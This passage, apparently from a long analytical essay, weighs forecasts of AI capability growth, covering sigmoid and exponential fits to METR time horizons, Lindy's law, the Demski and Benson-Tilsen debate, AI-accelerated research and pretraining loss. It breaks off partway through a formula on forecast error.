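The base component covers what a model can do without first reasoning in writing, and the reasoning component is zero for models that don't reason. Each follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth in base ability slowed as larger models became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the product of the two components rising. The product would also level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

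Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to highlight how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential improvement plausible. The version for ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same stated aim, but its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is a much stronger claim.

The single sigmoid fits the 15 models far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The two-part model's error is 204. But Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and a curve with more parameters usually has a lower error on such a test. They also measured error in raw time, which they had fitted the sigmoid to minimise, while METR's method minimises error in the logarithm of time.

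Measuring error in raw time gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 16² = 256 to the total squared error, while predicting eight minutes instead of four, a 100% error, adds only 4² = 16. The single sigmoid is therefore fitted mostly to the last few points. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

### What the next models did

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the single sigmoid implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR had already measured a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though that model was not among the 15. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours on METR's revised suite.

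The two-part model fit the data a little longer, because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week, so the levelling off did not happen when the model predicted. Someone could argue that a new breakthrough occurred, which Ge and colleagues had allowed for, but unless they define a breakthrough in advance, the model is consistent with either outcome.

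METR's original exponential was also wrong, in the other direction. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025. Doubling that every seven months gives about 16 hours for November 2026, less than half a working week. The comparison is rough because the task suites differ, but a forecaster who trusted the long-run trend would have expected much less progress than there was. This error supports the claim about fragility better than it supports the sigmoid.

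Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves more fairly. It fitted eight curves to early data, scored each on later data that had not been used to fit it, then extended the early period and repeated the test. Across METR's time horizons, Epoch's own capabilities index and a mathematics index, a pair of straight lines described the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. METR's horizons were on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line there means exponential growth. None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, so the test did not directly compare Ge and colleagues' explanation with the alternatives.

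A fourth index, from the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused training on these conditions. It also warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that a computer cannot easily check.

METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. The second reason is sound, but it also means the early data can't rule out a nearby ceiling. The newest points matter most for detecting a slowdown, and they are the least certain. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most other reasonable ways of analysing the data would lower the recent 50% horizons, and many would raise the 80% ones.

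The shape of a curve also depends on its vertical scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis compares the nearly straight line of Epoch's index with the steep curve of METR's horizons and argues that they are essentially the same picture with a different axis. Changing the scale can even add or remove an inflection point. A logistic curve has one when plotted in hours on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis its slope falls from the start.

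### Lindy's law

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepted that every exponential eventually levels off but denied that this is a reason to expect a slowdown now. He argued that forecasters had made the same mistake with solar power, predicting year after year that its growth was about to slow. In his view, forecasters should ideally understand what drives a trend. If they don't, they should use Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown cause will probably last about as long in the future as it already has.

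The rule follows from a simple argument. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far and will last D years in total. If we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, the fraction T/D is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if D is less than T + t, which is the same as T/D being greater than T/(T + t). So

chance of ending within t years = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

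Alexander dates the era of scaling, in which developers have built ever larger models, from 2019. With T = 7 years, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half when t equals T, so the median forecast is that the trend lasts another seven years.

Alexander writes that a process will continue for about as long again "on average", which is true of the median but not of the mean. If a process has lasted T years, its chance of lasting more than t further years is T/(T + t), which shrinks so slowly as t grows that the mean is infinite. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) describes a family of lifetime distributions in which that chance is (T/(T + t))ᶜ, and the mean is finite only if c is greater than 1. Alexander's 22% assumes that c is 1. If c is 2, the mean remaining life is exactly T, which matches a literal reading of "on average", but the chance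 of ending within two years rises from 22% to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

### When the rule is valid

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the argument famous. Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that in 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

In a sequel, the physicist Caves (2008) showed that the usual derivation of Gott's formula is flawed. The random-moment argument holds when we know that something is in progress but not how old it is. Once we know its age, the forecast depends on how common different lifetimes are among things of its kind. The formula is right only if the probability density of a lifetime D is proportional to 1/D², so that no lifetime is typical.

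Dogs do have a typical lifetime. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a better reason to use the rule. Suppose a trend has the same unknown risk of ending each year. If that risk were 50%, the trend would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving seven years, while at 5% it would have had about a 70% chance. So surviving for seven years is evidence that the risk is low. If we start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the calculation gives exactly t/(T + t). Ord concludes that the Lindy estimate is a good starting point when we have little other information.

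Some causes of AI progress, such as spending, chip production and electricity supply, have time scales that people can study. Alexander agrees that an explicit model of them would be better than his default. The default is mainly useful against someone who is confident that the trend will end early but has no such model.

### When the clock starts and what stops it

To apply the rule to AI, a forecaster has to decide when the trend began. Alexander's seven years cover AI progress in general, but the argument for short timelines depends on success on novel tasks, which has a shorter history. That history could start with the first reasoning models in late 2024, or with GPT-5's solution to Schmitt's open problem in December 2025.

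| Start of the trend | Years so far | Ends within two years | Ends within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (Alexander's choice) | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| Late 2024 | 2 | 50% | 71% |
| December 2025 | 1 | 67% | 83% |

The same rule can thus make another five years of the trend fairly likely or quite unlikely, depending on the starting date, and none of these dates is obviously wrong. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* makes the general point that a forecaster has to define a thing before counting its age. Its example is the covered carts in which bathers changed at the beach, which were in use from at least 1735 to the early 1920s. In their final years, the rule would have given them an even chance of lasting another 185 years or so.

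The end of the trend is just as hard to define. Alexander applies the law to the time until a trend "changes shape", and a trend can change shape by speeding up, so his 22% covers speedups as well as slowdowns. This definition also conflicts with his starting date, since Epoch AI found that the pace changed when reasoning models arrived in 2024. If the trend is dated from that change, the chance of another one within two years is about one half.

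The rule also doesn't specify how high the curve must go before AI counts as AGI. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's late-2026 results suggest. It would then reach one working month after about two doublings, or seven months, and ten working years after about nine doublings, or 32 months. If we date the trend from late 2024, the rule gives it a 76% chance of lasting long enough to reach the first horizon and a 43% chance for the second. If we date it from 2019, the chances are 92% and 72%. A forecaster still needs a reason to think that either horizon would amount to AGI.

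### Whether exponentials generally continue

Lizka Vaintrob has defended a related prior, that a curve which has been rising will probably keep rising even when nobody can explain why. According to Vaintrob, many such curves are stacks of sigmoids. Sceptics point out that whatever is driving the growth will run out, and they are often right, but then something new takes over and the quantity people cared about keeps growing. Forecasters underestimate this continued growth because they can see the obstacles ahead but not the inventions that will overcome them.

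Ge and colleagues also model progress as a stack of sigmoids, so the two sides largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether the next sigmoid will arrive in time. One critic of Vaintrob objected that nothing in this model determines how long the flat stretches between sigmoids will last, citing the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and interest in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. Someone replied that the winters are hard to find on a graph of computer chess performance. So progress on one task can continue through a slump, though chess is a narrow measure of AI.

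Other commenters offered counterexamples from outside AI. World population grew roughly exponentially for centuries, but its growth rate peaked about 60 years ago, and the population has since grown roughly linearly. Anyone who extended the past growth of Spain's economy in 2009 would probably have been wrong about the following decade. Vaintrob accepted that some curves have obvious limits, since nobody expects a fast-growing baby to weigh trillions of pounds by age ten. Vaintrob claimed only that the possibility of continued growth deserves some weight.

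That weaker claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how much weight the prior deserves. One commenter asked which kinds of trends the prior has worked well for, and the discussion produced examples on both sides but no count. A fair count would be difficult because people mostly notice exponential trends that have already lasted a long time, so a list of famous ones will make continued growth look more common than it is.

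Lewis, who also took part, pointed out that exponential growth cannot continue for very long periods. A population of 1,000 people growing at 0.9% a year would equal the number of atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. Growth is therefore very likely to reach a ceiling eventually, but it is hard to predict when it will slow. He guessed that a general prior should lean weakly towards an early slowdown, with many exceptions. He thought that knowledge of causes outweighs this prior in most fields, but was not sure that it does in AI.

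Even a strong version of Vaintrob's prior applies only where there is a curve to extend. METR has measured one for software tasks going back to 2019, but nobody has tracked how much worse models do on unfamiliar tasks over several model generations. The prior can therefore support a forecast that AI will complete longer software tasks, but a forecast about new kinds of task has to rely on an argument about how AI systems work.

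## Arguments from how AI systems are built and improved

There is no measured trend to extend for new kinds of task, so a forecast that AI will master them has to rest on some fact about how AI systems work. When Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked what justified the induction, Demski offered several such facts, about how developers train language models, how much data the models need, and how easily researchers can fix a weakness once they find it.

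### Three training stages and their ceilings

Demski first argued that language models had gone from writing at roughly elementary-school level in 2018 to graduate-school level in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because models learn mostly from what people have written. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it, but then argued that newer training methods have higher ceilings.

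| Training stage | What the model learns from | Highest level it could reach, according to Demski |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of human text | The next word in existing documents | Whatever people can produce in large quantities |
| Human feedback, used for ChatGPT in November 2022 | People's ratings of its answers | People's ability to tell better answers from worse |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, from September 2024 | Its own attempts that reached a correct answer | Whatever can be tested, which may be far above human level |

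Training on human feedback raises the limit on how good a model's answers can get, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In practice models don't reach that limit, because developers train a second model to imitate the raters, which it does imperfectly, and the raters are often in a hurry. When answers can be checked automatically, developers have the model reason through each problem many times and train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Demski expected some of the improvement to carry over to tasks that can't be checked automatically.

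The mathematical proofs of 2026 support the claim that training on checkable answers can take AI past human level. But the method may not get that far in practice, because it has nothing to reinforce until some attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 1%. Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems and working up, as long as they have a supply of problems at every level of difficulty.

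Benson-Tilsen also asked what Demski meant by "test". When Demski tries out his own ideas about category theory on a model and it makes mistakes, he is testing it in the ordinary sense, but he cannot judge millions of training examples this way. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He says an AI that learned to run a café the way models learn mathematics would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

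### Deductive and inductive closure

Demski next argued that a model might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning whatever follows from what people already know. For example, biologists may have published one fact and chemists another that together imply a new treatment, without anyone having read both. A model that has learned both literatures could draw the conclusion. Demski thought that a system able to do this across all fields would surpass every human expert at answering questions that require expertise, and that this would already be dangerous.

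He admitted that the models of 2025 could not do it. They resembled students who had memorised the textbook but never done the exercises. The idea also doesn't account for the computation required, since a conclusion can be within the deductive closure and still take too long to reach. For example, the best move in every chess position follows from the rules, but nobody has worked it out for most positions because the calculation is too long.

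The larger "inductive closure" adds whatever can be inferred from patterns in the known facts, then everything that follows from those additions, then further patterns, and so on. As evidence that models can take the inductive step, Demski cited the experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which a model sometimes worked out the code of an unnamed function. In an invented example, a model that learns the function turns 2 into 7 and 5 into 13 might write "double it and add 3".

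This example illustrates Benson-Tilsen's objection that the model was only attaching a label to mental elements it already had. The model already knew how to double and add, and it learned from the training which combination to use. A stronger experiment would hide a function that is hard to describe with any concept in the training data, then check whether the model could use the new concept elsewhere. Still, much scientific work consists of finding the right combination of known operations, so the result is some evidence for Demski's broader claim, even if it is weak evidence about new concepts.

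Benson-Tilsen's general answer to the talk of ceilings used Demski's image of water rising behind a dam. He accepted that the rise was alarming but attributed it to another dam upstream, which was now fully open. He thought models had improved because developers distilled a huge stock of human data into them, which could happen only once. Other streams, or sources of progress, might still flood the valley, but he did not see how anyone could be 60% confident that they would do so within five years. The gains of 2026 suggest that training on checkable answers was a large source of this kind.

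### Learning from less data

Language models need far more text than people do to learn a language. Demski once took this as a sign that they cannot represent human concepts and have to memorise many cases where a person would learn one rule. He changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. By his account, changes to the models' design and repeated passes over the same text were enough to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, a result his old view implied was impossible.

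Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much less competent than current models, so he did not see the point. Demski answered that the BabyLM teams had small budgets and that a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4 or higher. The result refutes Demski's former view. It is much weaker evidence that human-scale data could produce a model at GPT-4's level, because GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs but do little of the reasoning in dispute.

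Demski also noted that larger models generally learn more from the same data. He compared current models to a parrot trained on the whole internet, which might do well on textbook examples and badly on anything else simply because its brain is small. On that view, the weakness would fade as models grew. He did not think size could fix everything, because a standard language model of any size cannot match nested brackets beyond some depth, while a person can keep going with effort. He claimed that such models can match people's fast, intuitive pattern recognition, and that developers can build slower reasoning on top of it.

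### The ideas that may be missing

Benson-Tilsen's own argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer does not implement those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not a bridge. So AGI is probably a long way off, unless there is evidence to the contrary.
3. There is no strong evidence that we already have all or most of the ideas.
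4. We should therefore be fairly uncertain about when AGI will arrive, and spread our probabilities over a long period.

Demski agreed that new ideas are needed but expected them to be easier to find. He objected that the second step's reasoning would also have shown that bridges were a long way off, even though a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one. The main disagreement was over the third step. Demski thought that being able to talk to a computer as if it were a person was strong evidence, unless conversation turns out to require less intelligence than people assumed.

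The more ideas AGI still needs, the less likely it is that all of them will be found soon. If it needs five, and each has an independent 70% chance of being found within five years, the chance of finding all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Each idea would need about a 90% chance to reach Demski's 60%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since more money and talent would help with every idea, and one idea may make another unnecessary. Even so, Demski's estimate requires that few ideas are missing or that they are easy to find.

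Benson-Tilsen thinks the ideas are hard because of how evolution found them. Natural selection tested whole organisms over whole lifetimes. A mutation that slightly changed how a brain learns could spread because of its effects 20 years later, whether it affected half-second thoughts or five-year projects. AI developers mostly train models on short tasks with clear results, and test new methods in small training runs before using them in large ones. This is much faster, and Benson-Tilsen expects people to build AGI in about a millionth of the time evolution took to produce human intelligence. But it also favours abilities that show up quickly. He compares the results to those of lazy orchardists, who mostly pick the low-hanging fruit. Demski agreed with this part.

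Demski suggested that models might pick up some of the missing ideas from human writing. Benson-Tilsen replied that writing records the results of thinking but very little of the process. A published proof leaves out the false starts, the half-formed combinations and the small habits that led the mathematician to drop an approach. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they worked, but nobody can observe their own thinking in much detail. Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that their disagreement depended on whether "the important stuff" is present both in the data and in the kinds of program that training can find.

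Benson-Tilsen's argument about writing is strong against models trained only to predict text, but weaker against models trained on problems with checkable answers. Those models produce millions of their own false starts, and training rewards the habits that help them recover. This is a process of discovery, even if it is unlike a mathematician's, but it is limited to problems whose answers can be checked. The argument therefore still applies to the habits people use to choose a question or judge a half-finished theory.

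The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks that human intelligence depends mainly on one learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that this algorithm must be fairly simple because the genome has little room to describe it. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, so they improve quickly and then struggle to get much beyond what people already know. To make a model run a restaurant, developers would collect files from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant, whereas a person would learn on the job. The 2026 proofs count against this limit in mathematics, but the restaurant example does not depend on it.

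### A sceptic's predictions

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) argued that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI. He thought models were competent only at problems whose solutions were in their training data and at very similar problems. He made several predictions that can now be compared with events, and acknowledged that further progress might surprise him.

| Ruthenis's prediction in early 2025 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
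|---|---|
| AI would probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | The best models still failed more than half of its problems at the end of 2025 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring ever smaller improvements | GPT-6 Astra could do software tasks that take people a working week |
| Much longer reasoning would probably not lead to mathematics being "solved" | AI had proved or helped to prove several of the most famous conjectures |
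| Reports of AI innovating on its own would prove misleading or cherry-picked | Right about GPT-5's ten "solved" Erdős problems, wrong about the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond easily checked fields | Undecided, with the weakest AI results still in fields that are hard to check |
| Language models would be useful tools in the 2030s, but not AGI | Too early to judge |

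His predictions about checkable work have been poor. He was too optimistic about one mathematics benchmark, then far too pessimistic about mathematics overall. He had also written that he could not estimate what would follow if mathematics were solved, and that solving it might invalidate his other predictions. Mathematics is not solved, but AI has come much closer than he expected, as with the Riemann proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. By his own standard, this progress should lower confidence in his open predictions.

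Ruthenis was more accurate about judgement. He said that models seem clever in brainstorming because the user picks out the good ideas, and that people had been expecting an easy fix for this weakness since GPT-3.5. The research agents that wrote two rejected machine learning papers in 2026 had trouble picking out good ideas. Ruthenis guessed that a fix needed only a few more insights, which would take 5 to 15 years.

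### Repairing weaknesses one at a time

Whenever Benson-Tilsen named a weakness in language models during the live debate, Demski could suggest a way around it. Mateusz, an audience member, objected that Demski should learn from this pattern that there would be further weaknesses nobody had named yet. To expect superintelligence soon, Mateusz argued, Demski would need a theory of intelligence that covered them all.

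Demski replied that AI researchers can fail and try again, so they don't need a complete theory. They also don't need to fix every weakness themselves. If AI becomes good enough at AI research, it can take over that work while it still has basic weaknesses of its own. Benson-Tilsen thought this missed the point, because developers could keep adding tasks to the list of things AI does well, and it would still lack creativity if nothing they did was making it more creative.

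Retries are useful only if the list of weaknesses gets shorter. Suppose that researchers know of N weaknesses, and that each repair exposes m new ones on average. Then

total repairs needed = N / (1 − m)

Suppose an AI system has 20 known weaknesses, its developers repair four a year, and each repair exposes an average of m new ones. Repairing them all takes five years if m is 0, ten years if m is 0.5 and 50 years if m is 0.9. Doubling the speed of repairs halves these times, but if m is 1 or more, the work never ends at any speed.

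Nobody has measured m. Ord similarly argues that AI's repeated rise from poor to near-perfect benchmark scores doesn't reveal whether one more layer of ability remains to be mastered or ten. The evidence from the ARC tests is mixed. Each new format exposed another weakness, which suggests that earlier repairs had not removed a general fault, but developers fixed each weakness faster than the last. If the fixes keep getting faster, Demski could be right about the industry even if Benson-Tilsen is right about every individual model.

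### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

In Demski's other route to AGI, AI does not have to be creative. It would take over the laborious parts of research, giving human engineers more time to think, and changes as important as training on human feedback or on checkable answers would arrive more and more quickly.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to the excerpts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement,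 in which AI develops its own successors).

The estimate relies partly on the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, a doubling of the pace would mean AI alone had raised it by about 80%.

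METR cautioned that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. It added that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would like.

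Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR considered this very weak evidence, but even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with a doubling overall. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/12)

The overall speed-up is 2 when f, the share of the work that AI speeds up, is about 0.55. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only about 2.2, because people would still have to do the other 45% at the old pace. Further speed-up would then depend on whether the remaining work consists of routine tasks that AI will soon take over or the kind of thinking that Benson-Tilsen says cannot be hurried.

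Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people rather than contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

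A doubling is at the limit of what Benson-Tilsen thought likely, but he was talking about research that leads to AGI. He said he was making no claim about how quickly companies like OpenAI could do what they were already doing. METR's finding therefore refutes him only if the research METR measured is the kind that leads to AGI.

### Falling pretraining loss

Another measure of progress looks at the first training stage alone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

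loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for the company's models on a sample of its own code. The third column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
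|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving major open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and it began getting major results when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This is useful evidence because it compares different models on an ongoing test, though the newer model may also have been trained better after the first stage of training.

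*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one.

The faster fall need not mean that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to automation. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. A company that releases two years of stored-up progress over six months, along with the usual six months' worth, will seem to be moving five times as fast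 even if its researchers are working at the same pace as before. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, as Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what AI can do. Zvi points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours, mainly because of reasoning models and other improvements after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) presents a similar falling curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

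Pachocki's argument nevertheless comes closest in this debate to supplying the general fact that the induction needs. He says that developers have kept improving models on one simple measure, the loss, and that abilities nobody specifically trained for have kept appearing. If he is right, the same underlying process produces success on familiar and novel tasks. But researchers matched losses to abilities only after the abilities had appeared. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that they would emerge at those levels, and he does not know what will emerge at a loss of 0.70. A forecaster could predict the loss perfectly and still not know whether the next ability will be inventing concepts, choosing good experiments or something else.

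### From well-specified tasks to novel ones

Faster progress on well-specified tasks could support a forecast about novel ones, because it could be a sign that a general ability is growing faster or could help researchers find whatever current AI lacks.

METR's findings are weak evidence that a general ability is growing faster. Its index is biased towards tasks with checkable answers, as the benchmarks are, and the assessment didn't measure how much worse AI systems do on unfamiliar tasks. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

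The argument that faster AI progress will help researchers find what is missing depends on what kind of work AI research requires. Ord distinguishes hill climbing, in which researchers make many small changes and keep those that help, from rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units. Wiblin quotes him as saying that if AI research is mostly hill climbing, growth in AI's abilities could be explosive. AI may already be good enough for much of that work, because each change can be tested. Ord thinks current systems have not shown that they can produce the rare creative ideas.

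Pachocki expects AI's success in mathematics to be repeated in research on pretraining, possibly as soon as 2027. He points out that the field has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years, and a system that tries thousands of ideas should be good at finding those. But he acknowledges that the field relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A computer can check a proof, but an idea about pretraining has to be tested in a training run, and some ideas may work only in large, expensive runs. AI research therefore partly shares the features that made mathematics easy for AI, more so than most sciences do.

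Faster research on well-specified problems may also be enough to produce very capable AI, even if it remains unclear whether that AI is creative. This faster research makes Demski's second route more plausible than it was in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence that AI's success has been spreading to more creative tasks.

### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that even if language models never become AGI, something else might soon. He asked how far back in AI's history researchers would have to go to find the point where the path to AGI splits from the path to language models. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually pick the transformer, the 2017 design behind language models. Few people think AGI would require abandoning neural networks altogether, since the brain is one.

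Alexander then applied Lindy's law. Transformers were nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so the median wait for an advance of that size is 16 years. There is a 25% chance of the advance arriving within a third of the median time:

t / (T + t) = 1/4, so t = T/3

This gives a wait of three years for another advance like the transformer and about five for another like deep learning. Alexander concluded that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive within five years. He expected the real waits to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI will soon help them.

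The calculation estimates when some major advance will arrive, but that advance may not be the one AGI needs. By the same rule, the chance of another advance like the transformer within five years is 5/14, or 36%. If only one in three such advances would be enough for AGI, the chance falls to 12%. Alexander's argument is a good answer to the claim that AGI is a distant concern because it needs a new paradigm, but it does not come close to justifying a 60% chance by 2030.

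A new paradigm would also take time to exploit fully. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks most of that time went on building bigger models, and that companies could now give a promising new method enormous computing power almost at once. He adds that new paradigms have tended to arrive when old ones stopped improving, so progress resumed from where it had stalled. Benson-Tilsen largely agrees about the history. He thinks technology keeps advancing because people find new ideas when the old ones run out, so he does not treat the overall trend as evidence that the current ideas are sufficient.

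### Reasons to expect slower progress

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the pace of scientific progress, so his date is not directly comparable with forecasts that use less demanding definitions of AGI. One reason for his date is that he expects growth in computing power for AI to slow. Some of that growth came from companies spending more and diverting chips from other uses, which cannot continue indefinitely, and new chip factories take years to build. Human writing is also limited, and each year's new books and papers add little to the existing stock.

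The interview came before the main results of autumn 2026, which so far show no sign of the slowdown. METR found faster progress at Anthropic without faster growth in training compute, so better methods can make up for some of the limits Ord describes, at least for a while. His point about checkable rewards has held up better, since the most dramatic results of that autumn were in mathematics and computer science. In July he said that AI could prove statements within an existing theory but had not shown that it could create a theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. The later proofs were far more impressive than those he had seen, but they do not by themselves show that AI can create a theory.

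Demski also expected computing power to grow more slowly after about 2030, but drew a different conclusion, that AI would probably either arrive before the slowdown or take much longer. Benson-Tilsen saw no reason to concentrate the probability this way, arguing that AGI might need a little more work, a moderate amount, or a great deal.

The uncertainty about how much computing power AGI needs can be spread out evenly, as Benson-Tilsen wants, while the yearly chance of AGI still drops sharply after 2030, as Demski expects. Suppose AGI needs anywhere from zero to ten further tenfold increases in computing power, with every amount equally likely. If companies manage three increases in the five years to 2030, the chance of AGI in that period is 30%, or 6 percentage points a year. If each later increase takes five years, the chance falls to 2 points a year.

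In the same example, Demski needs much more for a 60% chance by 2030. He would have to think it 60% likely that three more increases, together with whatever improvements in method arrive in the meantime, are enough. If AGI needs an idea that more computing power cannot produce, the calculation does not apply. Ord allows for all these possibilities with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred.

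## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasters may be justified in extending a trend they can't explain if extending similar trends has usually worked. Researchers have checked whether it has, first for technologies such as solar panels and more recently for AI.

### Tests on past technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then used a method called hindcasting, in which they fitted a formula only to the data from before some past year and compared its predictions with what happened later.

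"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested six formulas for forecasting the cost of technologies. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law says that it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Production usually grew exponentially, which makes the two laws nearly equivalent, but their forecasts differ when the growth of production changes. Something similar could happen in AI. If growth in computing power slows, as Ord expects, extrapolating AI progress by date will be misleading, while extrapolating it by computing power might not be. A third formula, which combined the two laws, fitted past data well but forecast badly, much like the sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons.

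Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts should deteriorate. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. A forecast then goes wrong because the shocks accumulate and because the forecaster has only estimated the average change. The expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to

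τ + τ²/m

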